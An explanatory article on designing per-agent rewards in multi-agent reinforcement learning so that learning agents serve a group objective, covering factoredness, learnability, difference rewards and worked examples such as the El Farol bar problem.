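# Designing per-agent rewards so that a team of AIs serves a group objective

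## Many learning agents and one group objective

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, each by trial and error and each from its own reward. The people who build such a system usually care about the rewards only as a means to a group objective, such as moving packets quickly across a network or getting a group of planetary rovers to collect good data. Choosing rewards that serve the objective is hard. Wolpert and Tumer, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center who did much of the early work on this problem, describe it in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) as game theory in reverse. Game theorists usually take the players' payoffs as given and ask what the players will do, while the designer of a multi-agent system starts from the desired behaviour of the whole and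 looks for payoffs that will produce it.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it learns from the rewards alone. A very simple learner keeps a running estimate of the reward each action has tended to bring. It usually picks actions with high estimates, but sometimes tries others in case an estimate is wrong. After each reward, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards that reward. Modern systems replace the list of estimates with a large neural network, but the loop is much the same.

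When n such agents share an environment, their choices form a joint action (a₁, …, aₙ). The designer scores this joint action with a function G, the group objective. Each agent i learns from its own per-agent reward rᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), which may depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own. The designer must choose r₁, …, rₙ so that agents who are good at raising their own rewards also raise G.

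Training a single learner to control every agent is often impractical. Sixty agents with seven options each have 7⁶⁰ joint actions, about 5 × 10⁵⁰, and no learner can try more than a tiny fraction of them. In many applications there is also no central controller that can collect all the observations and send out all the orders. If each agent learns separately, it has only seven options to learn about. But the other agents are learning too, and as their behavior changes, what an agent learned about an action last month may no longer be true.

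Wolpert and Tumer point out that an artificial agent has no prior wants, so the designer can choose its entire reward. This gives the designer an advantage over a government trying to steer an economy, which can only add fines and subsidies to what people already want.

### Two obvious rewards

The simplest choice is the team reward, which gives every agent G itself as its reward. No agent can then increase its own reward by lowering G. But all agents receive the same reward regardless of what each one did. An agent that makes an excellent choice while the others choose badly gets a low reward and learns to avoid that choice, and an idle agent on a successful team learns to stay idle. These errors average out over time, but this takes longer in larger teams because each agent's effect on G is small compared with the combined effect of the others. The team reward also requires computing G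 for the whole system and broadcasting it to every agent.

The other obvious choice is a local score, which rewards each agent for its own results. A router gets credit for forwarding its packets fast, and a driver for arriving early. This reward responds strongly to the agent's own actions and is easy to measure, but it fails when one agent does better by making another do worse. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, every driver on a motorway at rush hour takes their own quickest route, and the traffic as a whole crawls. Local scores are harmless if the agents never get in each other's way, but they become less safe the more the agents share a resource such as a road or a budget.

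### A bar with seven nights

Both failures appear in a small problem that the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994, about a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. *Shedding light on El Farol* gives the standard numbers: 100 customers decide independently whether to go, the bar has 60 seats, and nobody enjoys a crowded evening. No forecast shared by all the customers can come true, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

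In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer have sixty agents each pick one of the seven nights in a week. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/3), which peaks at three visitors, and G for the week is the sum over the seven nights. If a night's worth is divided equally among its visitors, each gets exp(−y/3).

| Visitors on a night (y) | Enjoyment per visitor, exp(−y/3) | Worth of the night, y·exp(−y/3) |
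|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.513 | 1.027 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 1.104 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 1.054 |
| 8 | 0.0695 | 0.556 |
| 9 | 0.0498 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.0357 | 0.357 |
| 42 | 0.0000008 | 0.00003 |

Suppose the designer pays each agent its own enjoyment, exp(−y/3). As local rewards go this looks like a good one. An agent needs to know only the attendance on the night it chose, and the sixty rewards add up to exactly G. But an agent paid this way always prefers an emptier night. Whenever one night has at least two more visitors than another, somebody on the fuller night gains by switching, so attendance settles only when no two nights differ by more than one. With sixty agents that means nine visitors on four nights and eight on the other three:

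G = 4 × 9·exp(−9/3) + 3 × 8·exp(−8/3) = 4 × 0.448 + 3 × 0.556 ≈ 3.46

The best the sixty could do looks very different. Three of them go on each of six nights, and the remaining 42 crowd into the seventh:

G = 6 × 3·exp(−3/3) + 42·exp(−42/3) = 6 × 1.104 + 0.00003 ≈ 6.62

The seventh night is worth almost nothing, but it keeps 42 agents away from the other six nights. This would be hard on the 42 if they were people, but they are programs with no stake beyond the reward they receive, and G as written measures only the total.

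Suppose one of the 42 agents in the good arrangement moves to a night that has three visitors. Its own reward rises from under a millionth to 0.264. The three agents already there drop from 0.368 to 0.264 each, a combined loss of 0.313, so G falls by 0.049. The moving agent's reward includes its own gain but none of the others' loss, so it learns to make the move. Other agents then do the same, until attendance is even and nearly half of the achievable G is lost. Making the rewards sum to G doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that the group benefits from any change that benefits every agent, but this move benefits one agent at the expense of three others.

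If every agent instead receives G as its reward, the same move would lower that reward by 0.049, so the agent has a reason to stay where it is. But the agent can't easily detect such effects while the other 59 are still exploring. For example, in the even arrangement, an agent that moves from one night with nine agents to another, making them eight and ten, raises G by about 0.016. When all sixty pick at random, G varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 0.16, ten times the effect of that move. An agent would have to average over roughly a hundred weeks just to reduce the error in its estimate to the size of the effect, and the other agents would change their behavior in that time.

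Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated a larger bar with 168 learning agents and saw both patterns. Under equal shares, G got worse as the agents learned, and under the team reward, it slowly reached the optimum. In their terms, the equal share is not factored, because an agent can gain from a move that lowers G, and the team reward has poor learnability, because the effect of an agent's own action is hard to detect in it.

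### Nash equilibrium

The even arrangement is a Nash equilibrium for agents rewarded by exp(−y/3), meaning that no single agent can raise its own reward by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The table can be used to check this. An agent that moves from a night of nine to a night of eight makes that night one of nine, so its reward stays the same. An agent on a night of eight falls from 0.0695 to 0.0498 if it moves to another night of eight, and to 0.0357 if it moves to a night of nine. So the agents stay where they are, although G would nearly double if enough of them moved together in the right way.

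The arrangement with 42 agents on one night fails the same check, because any of the 42 can do better on another night. It passes under the team reward, because any agent that switches nights lowers G. Moving from the crowded night to a night of three lowers G by 0.049, moving from a night of three to the crowded night lowers it by 0.077, and moving between nights of three lowers it by 0.126. The two cases differ only in the agents' rewards, so the reward determines which joint choices are stable.

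A Nash equilibrium may be bad for the group, and learning agents may not find one. A game can have several equilibria, or none if each agent must settle on one fixed action. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if agents may choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Agents that explore and learn from noisy estimates may take very long to reach an equilibrium, or may wander near one without settling.

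### Credit across agents and across time

When a week at the bar ends with G at 3.46, credit assignment across agents means working out which of the sixty agents helped and which did harm. This is nearly the whole difficulty in the bar problem, because each pick affects only one week's G and the result is known immediately.

Suppose instead that the owner announced a single total at the end of the year. Each agent would then also have to work out which of its 52 picks had mattered. This problem, called credit assignment across time, also arises for a lone learner. A chess program that loses after sixty moves has to work out which ones were bad. A method that solves one problem may not solve the other. Even if a reward isolates exactly what one agent contributed over the year, the agent still can't tell from it in which week it made that contribution.

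Teams of language models, programs that read and write text and can operate other software, have both problems at once and on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, May 2026), a survey, describes Kimi Agent Swarm, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot in which one model learns by reinforcement to split up a task and assign the parts to sub-agents. Moonshot reported runs with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. If such a run is judged only once, on the finished work, the training method has to divide the credit or blame among hundreds of agents and, for each agent, among many actions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but Zhang notes that neither company has publicly disclosed whether it trains the agents to coordinate or only deploys them together.

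### Rewards, learning algorithms and instructions

A designer who is unhappy with a team's behaviour can change the reward, the learning algorithm or, if the agents can read, their instructions. The effects of these changes are easy to confuse from outside because they all appear as a change in G.

The reward determines which behaviour counts as better, and the learning algorithm affects only how the agent gets there: how often it explores, how far one reward shifts an estimate, and how quickly old experience loses weight. In the bar problem, a better algorithm only brings agents rewarded with exp(−y/3) to 3.46 sooner. It can help agents rewarded with G a good deal, because their difficulty is noise.

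Instructions can direct a language model without any training, because the model reads a prompt before it starts work and the designer can write a role or a plan into it. The bar's simple learners can't take instructions, since each has only seven numbers. With language models as the agents, the designer could tell eighteen of them which quiet night to attend and send the other 42 to the seventh night, and G would be 6.62 in the first week. But the designer needs a solution to the problem before writing that plan, and the plan is out of date as soon as the number of agents changes. If the agents also keep learning from exp(−y/3), every reward the 42 receive gives them a reason to depart from the plan.

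Experiments that compare rewards therefore need to keep everything else fixed. In the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues gave their agents the same learning rate and exploration schedule under every reward. With language models, the prompts also have to stay the same. Otherwise, a higher score may come more from a better-written role description than from the new reward.

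## Two tests for a per-agent reward

The equal share at the bar was not factored, and the team reward had poor learnability. Wolpert and Tumer define both properties precisely enough to test any candidate reward. Factoredness compares how the reward ranks an agent's actions with how G ranks them. Learnability compares the agent's influence on its own reward with everyone else's. They define both for whole histories of a system, in which a change now may have effects much later, but the formulas below are simpler versions for a single joint choice.

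### Factoredness

Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the agents except agent i. The reward rᵢ is factored if, for every a₋ᵢ and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′ open to the agent,

sgn[rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] = sgn[G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)]

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. In words: hold the teammates still and let one agent switch. Its reward must rise if G rises, fall if G falls, and stay the same if G does. The sizes of the two changes don't have to match. The condition also leaves the other agents' rewards out of account, so a switch that raises both rᵢ and G may still cost a teammate a great deal.

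*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a small example in which a per-agent reward fails. Two routers have one packet each to send. Each can use a shared link, which costs x³ in total when x packets cross it, or its own second link, which costs 2 per packet. A router that doesn't know the other's choice compares a cost of 1 with a cost of 2 and takes the shared link. Both do so, and the total cost is 8. It would have been 4 if both had used their second links, and 3 if only one had. Suppose the designer sets each router's reward to the negative of what its chosen link costs a lone packet. If one router is already on the shared link, the other raises its reward from −2 to −1 by joining it, but the total cost rises from 3 to 8.

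Many rewards pass on some switches and fail on others. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) suggests several ways to measure a degree of factoredness, including the probability that a random switch changes the reward and G in the same direction. In the bar example, each of the 60 agents can switch to any of six other nights, so there are 360 possible switches. The equal share leads to the even arrangement, where 252 switches would raise G but lower the reward of the agent that switched, and the other 108 would change neither. In the best arrangement, any of the 42 agents on the crowded night could raise its own reward but lower G by switching to any other night, which again makes 252 switches.

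Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's intelligence as the fraction of its alternatives that would have left it no better off, given what its teammates did. With a factored reward, this fraction is the same whether one computes it from rᵢ or from G, so an agent that gets better at earning its reward also gets better at serving the group. With the equal share, the two values can differ widely. In the even arrangement, every agent has an intelligence of 1 by its own reward, because no switch would increase that reward. By G, an agent on a night of eight has an intelligence of 0, because all six of its possible switches would have increased G.

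### The form of every factored reward

Wolpert and Tumer also proved a theorem that describes all the factored rewards at once. A reward is factored exactly when it has the form

rᵢ(a) = Φᵢ(a₋ᵢ, G(a))

where Φᵢ increases with G for any fixed a₋ᵢ. The agent's own action may affect its reward only through G.

If the reward has this form, it increases with G whenever the teammates' actions are fixed, so it is factored. Conversely, if the reward is factored, then by definition any two of the agent's actions that give the same G against the same teammates must also give the same reward. The reward is therefore a function of a₋ᵢ and G alone. For fixed a₋ᵢ, that function must increase with G, or the signs in the definition would disagree.

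The team reward, Φᵢ = G, is the simplest case. It is factored in every environment because any change that raises the agent's reward raises G by the same amount. By the theorem, the reward also stays factored if the designer subtracts from G a term that depends only on the teammates, or multiplies G by a positive factor that depends only on them. Subtraction is more useful because a well-chosen term can cancel much of the variation that the teammates cause, which is the idea behind difference rewards.

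The theorem compares actions against fixed teammates, but a real learner averages over teammates that keep changing, so some factored rewards can teach it the worse action. Suppose one action always gives G = 1, and another gives G = 0 or G = 3 depending on a teammate's coin flip. The second is better for the group because G averages 1.5. If the agent's reward is √G, which is factored because square roots preserve order, the first action gives an average reward of 1 and the second only 0.87, so the agent learns the first. Subtracting a term from G that depends only on the teammates doesn't cause this problem as long as they choose independently of the agent, since it shifts both averages by the same amount.

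### Learnability and opacity

The learnability of a reward, for agent i at a joint action a, is a ratio:

Λᵢ = (average of |rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a)| over the agent's alternatives aᵢ′) ÷ (average of |rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ′) − rᵢ(a)| over the teammates' alternatives a₋ᵢ′)

The numerator is the signal, which is how far the reward moves when only this agent changes its action. The denominator is the noise, which is how far the reward moves when only the others change theirs. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change the ratio, because the signal and the noise grow by the same factor. Letting the agent observe some of its teammates before it acts raises the ratio, because the signal stays the same and only the part of their behaviour that the agent can't see still counts as noise.

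If 100 agents each add +1 or −1 to G at random, switching one agent's choice changes G by 2, while the total from the other 99 has a standard deviation of √99, or about 10. To learn which choice is better, an agent that receives G as its reward has to compare its average reward after +1 with its average after −1. If it splits m trials equally between them, the standard error of the difference is about 2 × 10/√m. It takes roughly 400 trials to bring this down to 1, at which point the true difference of 2 is two standard errors from zero. With n agents, it takes about 4(n − 1) trials, so an agent in a team of 10,000 needs about 40,000. This assumes that the other agents keep choosing at random throughout.

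*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003) uses a later version of learnability close to this calculation. It divides the difference in expected reward between two actions by the standard deviation that remains when the agent's own action is fixed. This ratio is 2/10, or 0.2, for the 100 agents and 0.02 for 10,000 agents. The paper also reports a packing problem in which each of twenty agents chose a bin for one item and the group tried to fill as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the team reward used 7.84 bins on average, and none of their runs came within one bin of the best result. The same learners with a difference reward used 3.52 bins on average, and 64% of their runs came within one bin of the best result.

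The team reward also performed poorly in all six versions of the sixty-agent bar that Wolpert and Tumer tried, even though it is factored. The versions differed in how many nights a week each agent attended, from one to six.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, use a related measure called opacity, which puts the noise in the numerator. For each combination of alternatives, they divide the change in reward due to the teammates by the change due to the agent, then average these ratios. A reward with zero opacity depends only on the agent's own action. They use opacity because they can prove that an agent's expected opacity limits how close its expected intelligence can get to 1. Low opacity is therefore necessary for high expected intelligence but doesn't guarantee it, although they report that the limit is usually tight in practice.

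Their example is a company that gives its employees stock options. The options are roughly factored, since what is good for the company is also good for the employee. But they tend to work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

### Why the two tests conflict

A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own action, so it has the form rᵢ = ψ(aᵢ). If it is also factored, G must rank the agent's actions in the same order whatever the teammates do. This holds in some problems, such as when 100 agents each add +1 or −1 to G. Adding +1 is always better, so a reward equal to the agent's own number passes both tests perfectly.

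An agent's best action usually depends on what the other agents do. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, one agent picks a number x, another picks y, and G is the product xy. If y is 2, raising x from 1 to 3 takes G from 2 to 6. If y is −2, the same change takes G from −2 to −6. A reward computed from x alone changes the same way in both cases, so it can't follow G in both. The bar example has the same difficulty because the best night for one agent depends on which nights the other 59 choose. *A Survey of Collectives* concludes that in general a group can't have rewards that are both factored and perfectly learnable for all its agents.

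A designer therefore has to trade one against the other. Wolpert and Tumer recommend putting more weight on factoredness as the agents get closer to an equilibrium, because otherwise they may settle at the wrong one. Some evidence also supports giving up a little factoredness. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert and Lawson (2001) simulated 50 agents whose choices set the starting state of a system. The system then evolved by a fixed rule, and G scored the result. Some rewards that were not exactly factored, but had much lower opacity than the factored versions, consistently gave a higher G. Several of their rewards also beat the team reward when the agents could observe only part of the system and the team reward used all of it.

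The experiments used simple artificial systems with linear and quadratic rules, so a designer can't tell from them how much misalignment is safe. The equal share at the bar shows that too much can hurt.

### How many trials it takes to learn from G alone

The calculation with 100 agents assumed a crude learner that only averages its rewards. A better algorithm might need far fewer trials, for example by having the agents coordinate their experiments. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved a limit on how far a better algorithm can reduce the number of trials.

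Their problem has a single step and no observations. Each of n agents has two actions, one of which earns a local reward of 1 and the other 0. A coin flip for each agent decides in advance which action earns the 1. G is the average of the n local rewards, so the best policy scores 1. This is the problem with +1 and −1, except that the scale is different and nobody knows which action is better. The learner controls all the agents at once and can choose any joint action on each trial, but its only feedback is G.

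The proof counts how many different answers such a learner could give:

1. G can take only n + 1 values: 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. After m trials, the learner has seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible sequences of rewards.
2. If the learner is deterministic, its final policy depends only on that sequence. So it can output at most (n + 1)ᵐ different policies.
3. Any one policy, fixed before the coin flips, is right for about half of the agents. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent coin flips is likely to stray from one half, its chance of being right for 90% of them is at most exp(−0.32n).
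4. The chance that any policy on the list is that good is therefore at most (n + 1)ᵐ · exp(−0.32n). If this is below 1/4, there must be some setting of the coins on which the learner fails to get within 5% of the best score.

Solving for m gives the number of trials that the learner needs:

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

The logarithms are natural. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to learners that make random choices. For 100 agents, a single policy has about one chance in 10¹⁴ of being good enough. Six trials allow about 10¹² different policies, which is too few, so the learner needs at least seven trials.

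Counting bits also shows the limit. The learner has to find out n yes-or-no facts, but one value of G carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is under 17 bits per trial for 100,000 agents.

| Agents (n) | Fewest trials the bound allows | Trials for simple averaging, 4(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 3,996 |
| 10,000 | 348 | 39,996 |
| 100,000 | 2,780 | 399,996 |

The last column comes from the earlier calculation. All the agents can average over the same trials, and about 98% of them then pick the right action, which is within the 5% margin. The best possible learner lies between the two columns, and both columns grow almost in proportion to team size.

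Bagnell and Ng illustrate their result with 100,000 traffic lights that get one trial a day, and remark that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days, or 274 years. Their formula gives about 2,780 days, or seven and a half years. The larger figure leaves out the formula's factor of 0.32 and its division by log(n + 1), which is about 11.5 here. But the formula gives only a lower limit on the learning time, and simple averaging would take longer than 100,000 days.

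The bound applies to a learner with full central control, so dividing the work among separate agents can't avoid it. More information can, because a designer who knows the formula for G, or can measure parts of it, can give each agent a reward that the value of G alone doesn't determine. The bound also describes the worst case, and teams have learned well from a shared reward on some tasks that look harder.

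### What local rewards add

In the one-step problem, if each agent can see its own local reward of 0 or 1, a single trial is enough for a team of any size. Each agent then repeats its action if it earned 1 and switches if it earned 0.

Bagnell and Ng prove a more general result for problems with many steps, random events and unknown rules. The agents form a network, and each agent's next state depends on its own action and the states of its neighbours. If the learner sees every local reward, the number of trials it needs grows only as O(log n). The learner explores for m trials, uses the data to estimate each agent's state transitions and rewards, and then computes the best joint policy in the estimated model.

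The logarithm comes from having to get many estimates right at once. The number of estimates grows in proportion to n, so a larger team has more chances of a bad one. But the chance that each estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, so doubling the team adds only a fixed number to the trials needed.

The result assumes that the learner knows which agents are neighbours and that no neighbourhood has more than B members, however large the team gets. It also assumes there is an exploration policy, meaning a way of acting that gives every local situation a reasonable chance of occurring. Acting at random is enough if every agent starts in a random state. But the guaranteed chance of seeing a particular situation falls exponentially with B. With two equally likely states and two actions per agent, that chance is 1 in 64 per trial for a neighbourhood of five and about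 1 in 2 million for a neighbourhood of twenty. The theorem would be of little use at the bar, where every agent is effectively a neighbour of all the others. It also covers only the number of trials, and Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that solving the estimated model can take a great deal of computation.

The theorem also assumes that G is the average of the local rewards, which is how Bagnell and Ng define it. Their learner uses the local rewards as measurements of the parts of G and then picks the policy with the highest total, rather than leaving each agent to pursue its own part. So the theorem doesn't justify rewarding agents with whatever local score is convenient, or even with local scores that sum to G. At the bar, a planner that learned the formula exp(−y/3) from the equal shares could work out the best arrangement, while agents that each pursue their own share settle into the even one.

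Bagnell and Ng's two demonstrations fall on either side of this distinction. In the first, each of hundreds of independent agents had a right action, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one, which did so with probability 0.2. Two learners each built a model of the local rewards. One estimated them from G by least squares, and the other observed them directly and needed far fewer trials. Since no agent affected another, the best action for each agent was also the best for the group.

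The second used SysAdmin, a standard test problem where computers in a ring fail at random, more often when a neighbour has failed, and the agents choose which machines to reboot. The agents learned by REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. With the global reward, the number of trials they needed grew roughly in line with the number of agents. With rewards from their own neighbourhood only, they needed about the same number at every size tested, up to more than 100 machines. But Bagnell and Ng point out that this local version isn't guaranteed to reach the best joint policy. A failure can spread round the ring, and an agent rewarded only for its own neighbourhood gets no reward for preventing damage further along.

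## Difference rewards, which pay an agent for the change it makes

A difference reward starts from G, so it covers the whole system, unlike a neighbourhood reward. The designer then subtracts the value of G for a slightly different joint action.

### Two values of G

Once all the agents have acted, the designer computes the reward for agent i in three steps:

1. Compute G for what actually happened.
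2. Replace agent i's action with a fixed default cᵢ, leave all the other actions alone, and compute G again.
3. Subtract the second value from the first.

Dᵢ(a) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

If the default is to do nothing, Dᵢ is positive when the group did better with the agent's action than without it, and negative when it did worse.

The second term depends on the teammates and the default, but not on what agent i did. Call it h(a₋ᵢ). If agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the others stay put, its reward changes by

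[G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − h(a₋ᵢ)] − [G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − h(a₋ᵢ)] = G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The two h terms cancel, so the reward changes by exactly as much as G does and is therefore factored. The proof doesn't require a sensible h, so a badly chosen default can make the reward noisy but can't make an agent gain from a switch that lowers G. The equal changes also mean that a joint choice is stable under difference rewards exactly when it is stable under the team reward.

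### The fourth visitor

At the bar, let the default be staying at home. Removing an agent changes the attendance only on the night it chose, so the other six nights cancel. An agent on a night with y visitors, itself included, receives

D = y·exp(−y/3) − (y − 1)·exp(−(y − 1)/3)

| Visitors, including the agent | Equal share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.077 |
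| 4 | 0.264 | −0.049 |
| 7 | 0.097 | −0.133 |
| 8 | 0.069 | −0.123 |
| 9 | 0.050 | −0.108 |
| 10 | 0.036 | −0.091 |
| 42 | 0.0000008 | −0.00001 |

The fourth visitor to a night reduces the other three visitors' combined enjoyment by more than it gains, so its difference reward is negative, at −0.049. An agent on the night with 42 visitors receives almost exactly zero, so it does better to stay there than to become the fourth visitor on another night.

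With attendance spread evenly, an agent on a night of nine receives −0.108. If it moves to another night of nine, it becomes the tenth visitor and receives a better reward, −0.091. Agents on a night of eight gain from any move. The even spread is therefore not stable, although agents paid by equal shares get stuck there. Beyond seven visitors, each newcomer does less harm than the one before because there is less enjoyment left to spoil. Agents on the busy nights therefore do better by moving to the busiest one, and attendance falls on the others.

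The reward is also much less noisy than G. When all sixty agents pick at random, its standard deviation is about 0.037, compared with 0.16 for G. To detect the gain of 0.016 from moving between two nights of nine, an agent has to average over about five weeks instead of a hundred. The agent needs to know only how many visitors came on its own night.

Difference rewards don't add up to G, so they aren't shares of it. In the best arrangement, where G is 6.62, the sixty rewards sum to about 1.38. In the even arrangement, G is 3.46 but the rewards sum to about −6.8, because every night is so full that each visitor's presence lowers G.

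### Choosing the default

Wolpert and Tumer call this kind of reward the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer point out in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that replacing the agent's action is a purely mathematical operation. Unlike in the film, everyone else's behaviour stays the same, even if they would really have acted differently.

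Absence is only one possible default. In the bar example, the designer could also compare the agent's choice with a visit on all seven nights, or with an average action that puts one seventh of a visitor on each night. An agent that attends once a week can't take either action, but G can still be computed for both. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, warn that designers who use such impossible actions must check that G is defined for them.

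The default affects how much noise remains. If the default is absence, the reward depends on the crowd on the night the agent chose. If the default is a visit every night, the second term adds a visitor to each of the six nights the agent didn't choose, so the reward depends on the crowds on those six nights. At the sixty-agent bar, this roughly doubles the noise when everyone picks at random.

A difference reward that compares the team's result with what it would have been if the agent were absent resembles the payments that the economists Groves and Vickrey devised to charge people for the costs they impose on others.

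### The aristocrat utility

Instead of comparing the agent's action with one default, the designer can compare it with everything the agent might have done. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average G that the agent would have obtained by redrawing its action from its own policy πᵢ:

AUᵢ(a) = G(a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b)·G(b, a₋ᵢ)

where b runs over all the agent's actions. The reward is positive when the agent did better than its own average against those teammates, and negative when it did worse.

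If the default for one of the 42 agents on the crowded night in the best arrangement is to pick each night with probability 1/7, six of its seven options would lower G by 0.049, so G would average 0.042 below its actual value. The agent receives +0.042 for staying and would receive −0.007 for moving. If the default is absence, the two rewards are about 0 and −0.049, so the difference between staying and moving is still 0.049.

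That gap is the signal, and by the proof above it is the same for every reward of the form G − h(a₋ᵢ). The most learnable reward in the family is therefore the one with the least noise. If the teammates choose independently of the agent, the best h can be found as follows:

1. For each action b, the noise is the variance of G(b, a₋ᵢ) − h(a₋ᵢ) as the teammates vary. The aim is to minimise the average of these variances, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.
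2. Constants don't affect a variance. So measure G for each action from that action's own average, and measure h from its average too.
3. For any one choice by the teammates, h is now a single number that should lie as close as possible, in squared distance, to several weighted numbers. Their weighted mean is the closest.
4. So h should be the average of G over the agent's own actions, give or take a constant. Subtracting it from G gives the aristocrat utility.

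Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states the result for a more general definition of learnability, where it holds under some approximations.

The average in the aristocrat utility depends on the agent's policy, so it goes out of date when the agent learns from this new reward and its policy changes. The designer can avoid this by fixing the probabilities in advance, for example by treating all actions as equally likely. Another option is to use the average action as the default action. This needs only one extra evaluation of G instead of one for each possible action, but G at the average action generally only approximates the average of G.

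### What happened at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues used absence as the default in their bar problem, which has 168 agents and an ideal attendance of six per night. Agents given the difference reward found the best arrangement, with six visitors on each of six nights and 132 on the seventh. In a typical run at week 2,000, the average G was 13.05, compared with 6.01 for the team reward and 3.25 for equal shares. Agents given the team reward took about 6,500 weeks to reach the optimum, more than thirty times as long as those given the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night counted towards G, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those given the difference reward.

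Wolpert and Tumer later compared all three defaults in the six versions of the sixty-agent bar, averaging results over 20 runs. As the number of nights each agent attended rose from one to six, they raised the ideal crowd size from 3 to 15 to keep congestion comparable.

| Second term | One night a week | Six nights a week | Attendance figures needed for one-night visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action | Good | Good | All seven nights |
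| Absent | Good | Slightly worse | The night attended |
| Present every night | Poor | As good as average action | The six other nights |
| None (team reward) | Poor | Much worse | All seven nights |

The pattern fits the account of noise. For an agent that goes out six nights a week, treating it as present every night changes only one night and is close to its average action, while treating it as absent removes all six. For an agent that goes out once a week, treating it as absent is the smaller change.

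A temperature setting controlled exploration, and higher values made the agents choose more randomly. Each reward ran at its best temperature, which was 0.01 to 0.02 for the difference rewards and 0.1 to 0.2 for the team reward. The team reward's poor results therefore aren't due to a temperature chosen for the other rewards.

With one night a week, the average-action reward worked over a wide range of temperatures and failed only when the choices became almost random. The absence reward worked over a narrower range because it depended more on sufficient exploration. The other two rewards worked only over narrow ranges and scored lower even at their best.

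Wolpert and Tumer guessed the average action by giving every agent the same default, which treated all nights as equally likely. They expected this guess to be more accurate early in learning than later, when agents have specialised. In the best arrangement, for example, 42 of the 60 agents nearly always choose the same night. Wolpert and Tumer suggested updating the default during the run.

### When doing nothing always earns zero

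The absent default can hold learning back, as a problem with faulty sensors shows. Each sensor has a fixed error, and the group must choose which ones to switch on so that the average error is as close to zero as possible. *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems*, by HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer, gives an example with six sensors whose errors are −0.19, 0.54, 0.10, −0.14, −0.05 and 0.21. The best single sensor is off by 0.05. The first and last average to an error of 0.01, but adding the second raises it to about 0.19.

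One agent controls each sensor. If the default is "off", an agent that stays off always receives zero, because its action is the same as the default. An agent that switches on receives a reward that depends on which others are on. A few bad results early in learning push its estimate of the reward for switching on below zero. After that it stays off except when it explores, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate.

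HolmesParker and colleagues found that this reward still did far better than the team reward with up to 1,000 sensors, but its performance fell beyond that number. At 10,000 sensors, the agents typically kept fewer than 10% switched on, although the theoretical optimum is about half. An aristocrat-style reward, which averages over "on" and "off", gave much lower errors at that size, although it kept too many sensors on, at nearly 80%. Both rewards are factored and the agents had the same information, so the results differed because one reward was easier to learn from. HolmesParker and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate would also help, because a few bad results would shift the estimate less.

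Tumer and Wolpert had found the aristocrat utility best on the same problem with 100 to 1,000 devices. After 200 steps with 1,000 devices, it did up to twenty times better than a simple search that kept any random change that helped. Under the team reward and the wonderful life utility, errors fell no faster as the team grew than they did when devices were chosen at random.

### Rovers and aircraft

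Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, tested difference rewards on simulated planetary rovers. The rovers drive around a plane and observe points of scientific interest. Only the closest observation of each point counts:

G = Σ_p V_p / (squared distance from point p to the nearest rover)

V_p is the value of point p, and distances below 5 count as 5. The full score sums this over the 15 steps of an episode. Each rover keeps ten small neural networks. It drives for one episode with a mutated copy of one of them, scores the copy with the rover's reward, and discards the worst network it has.

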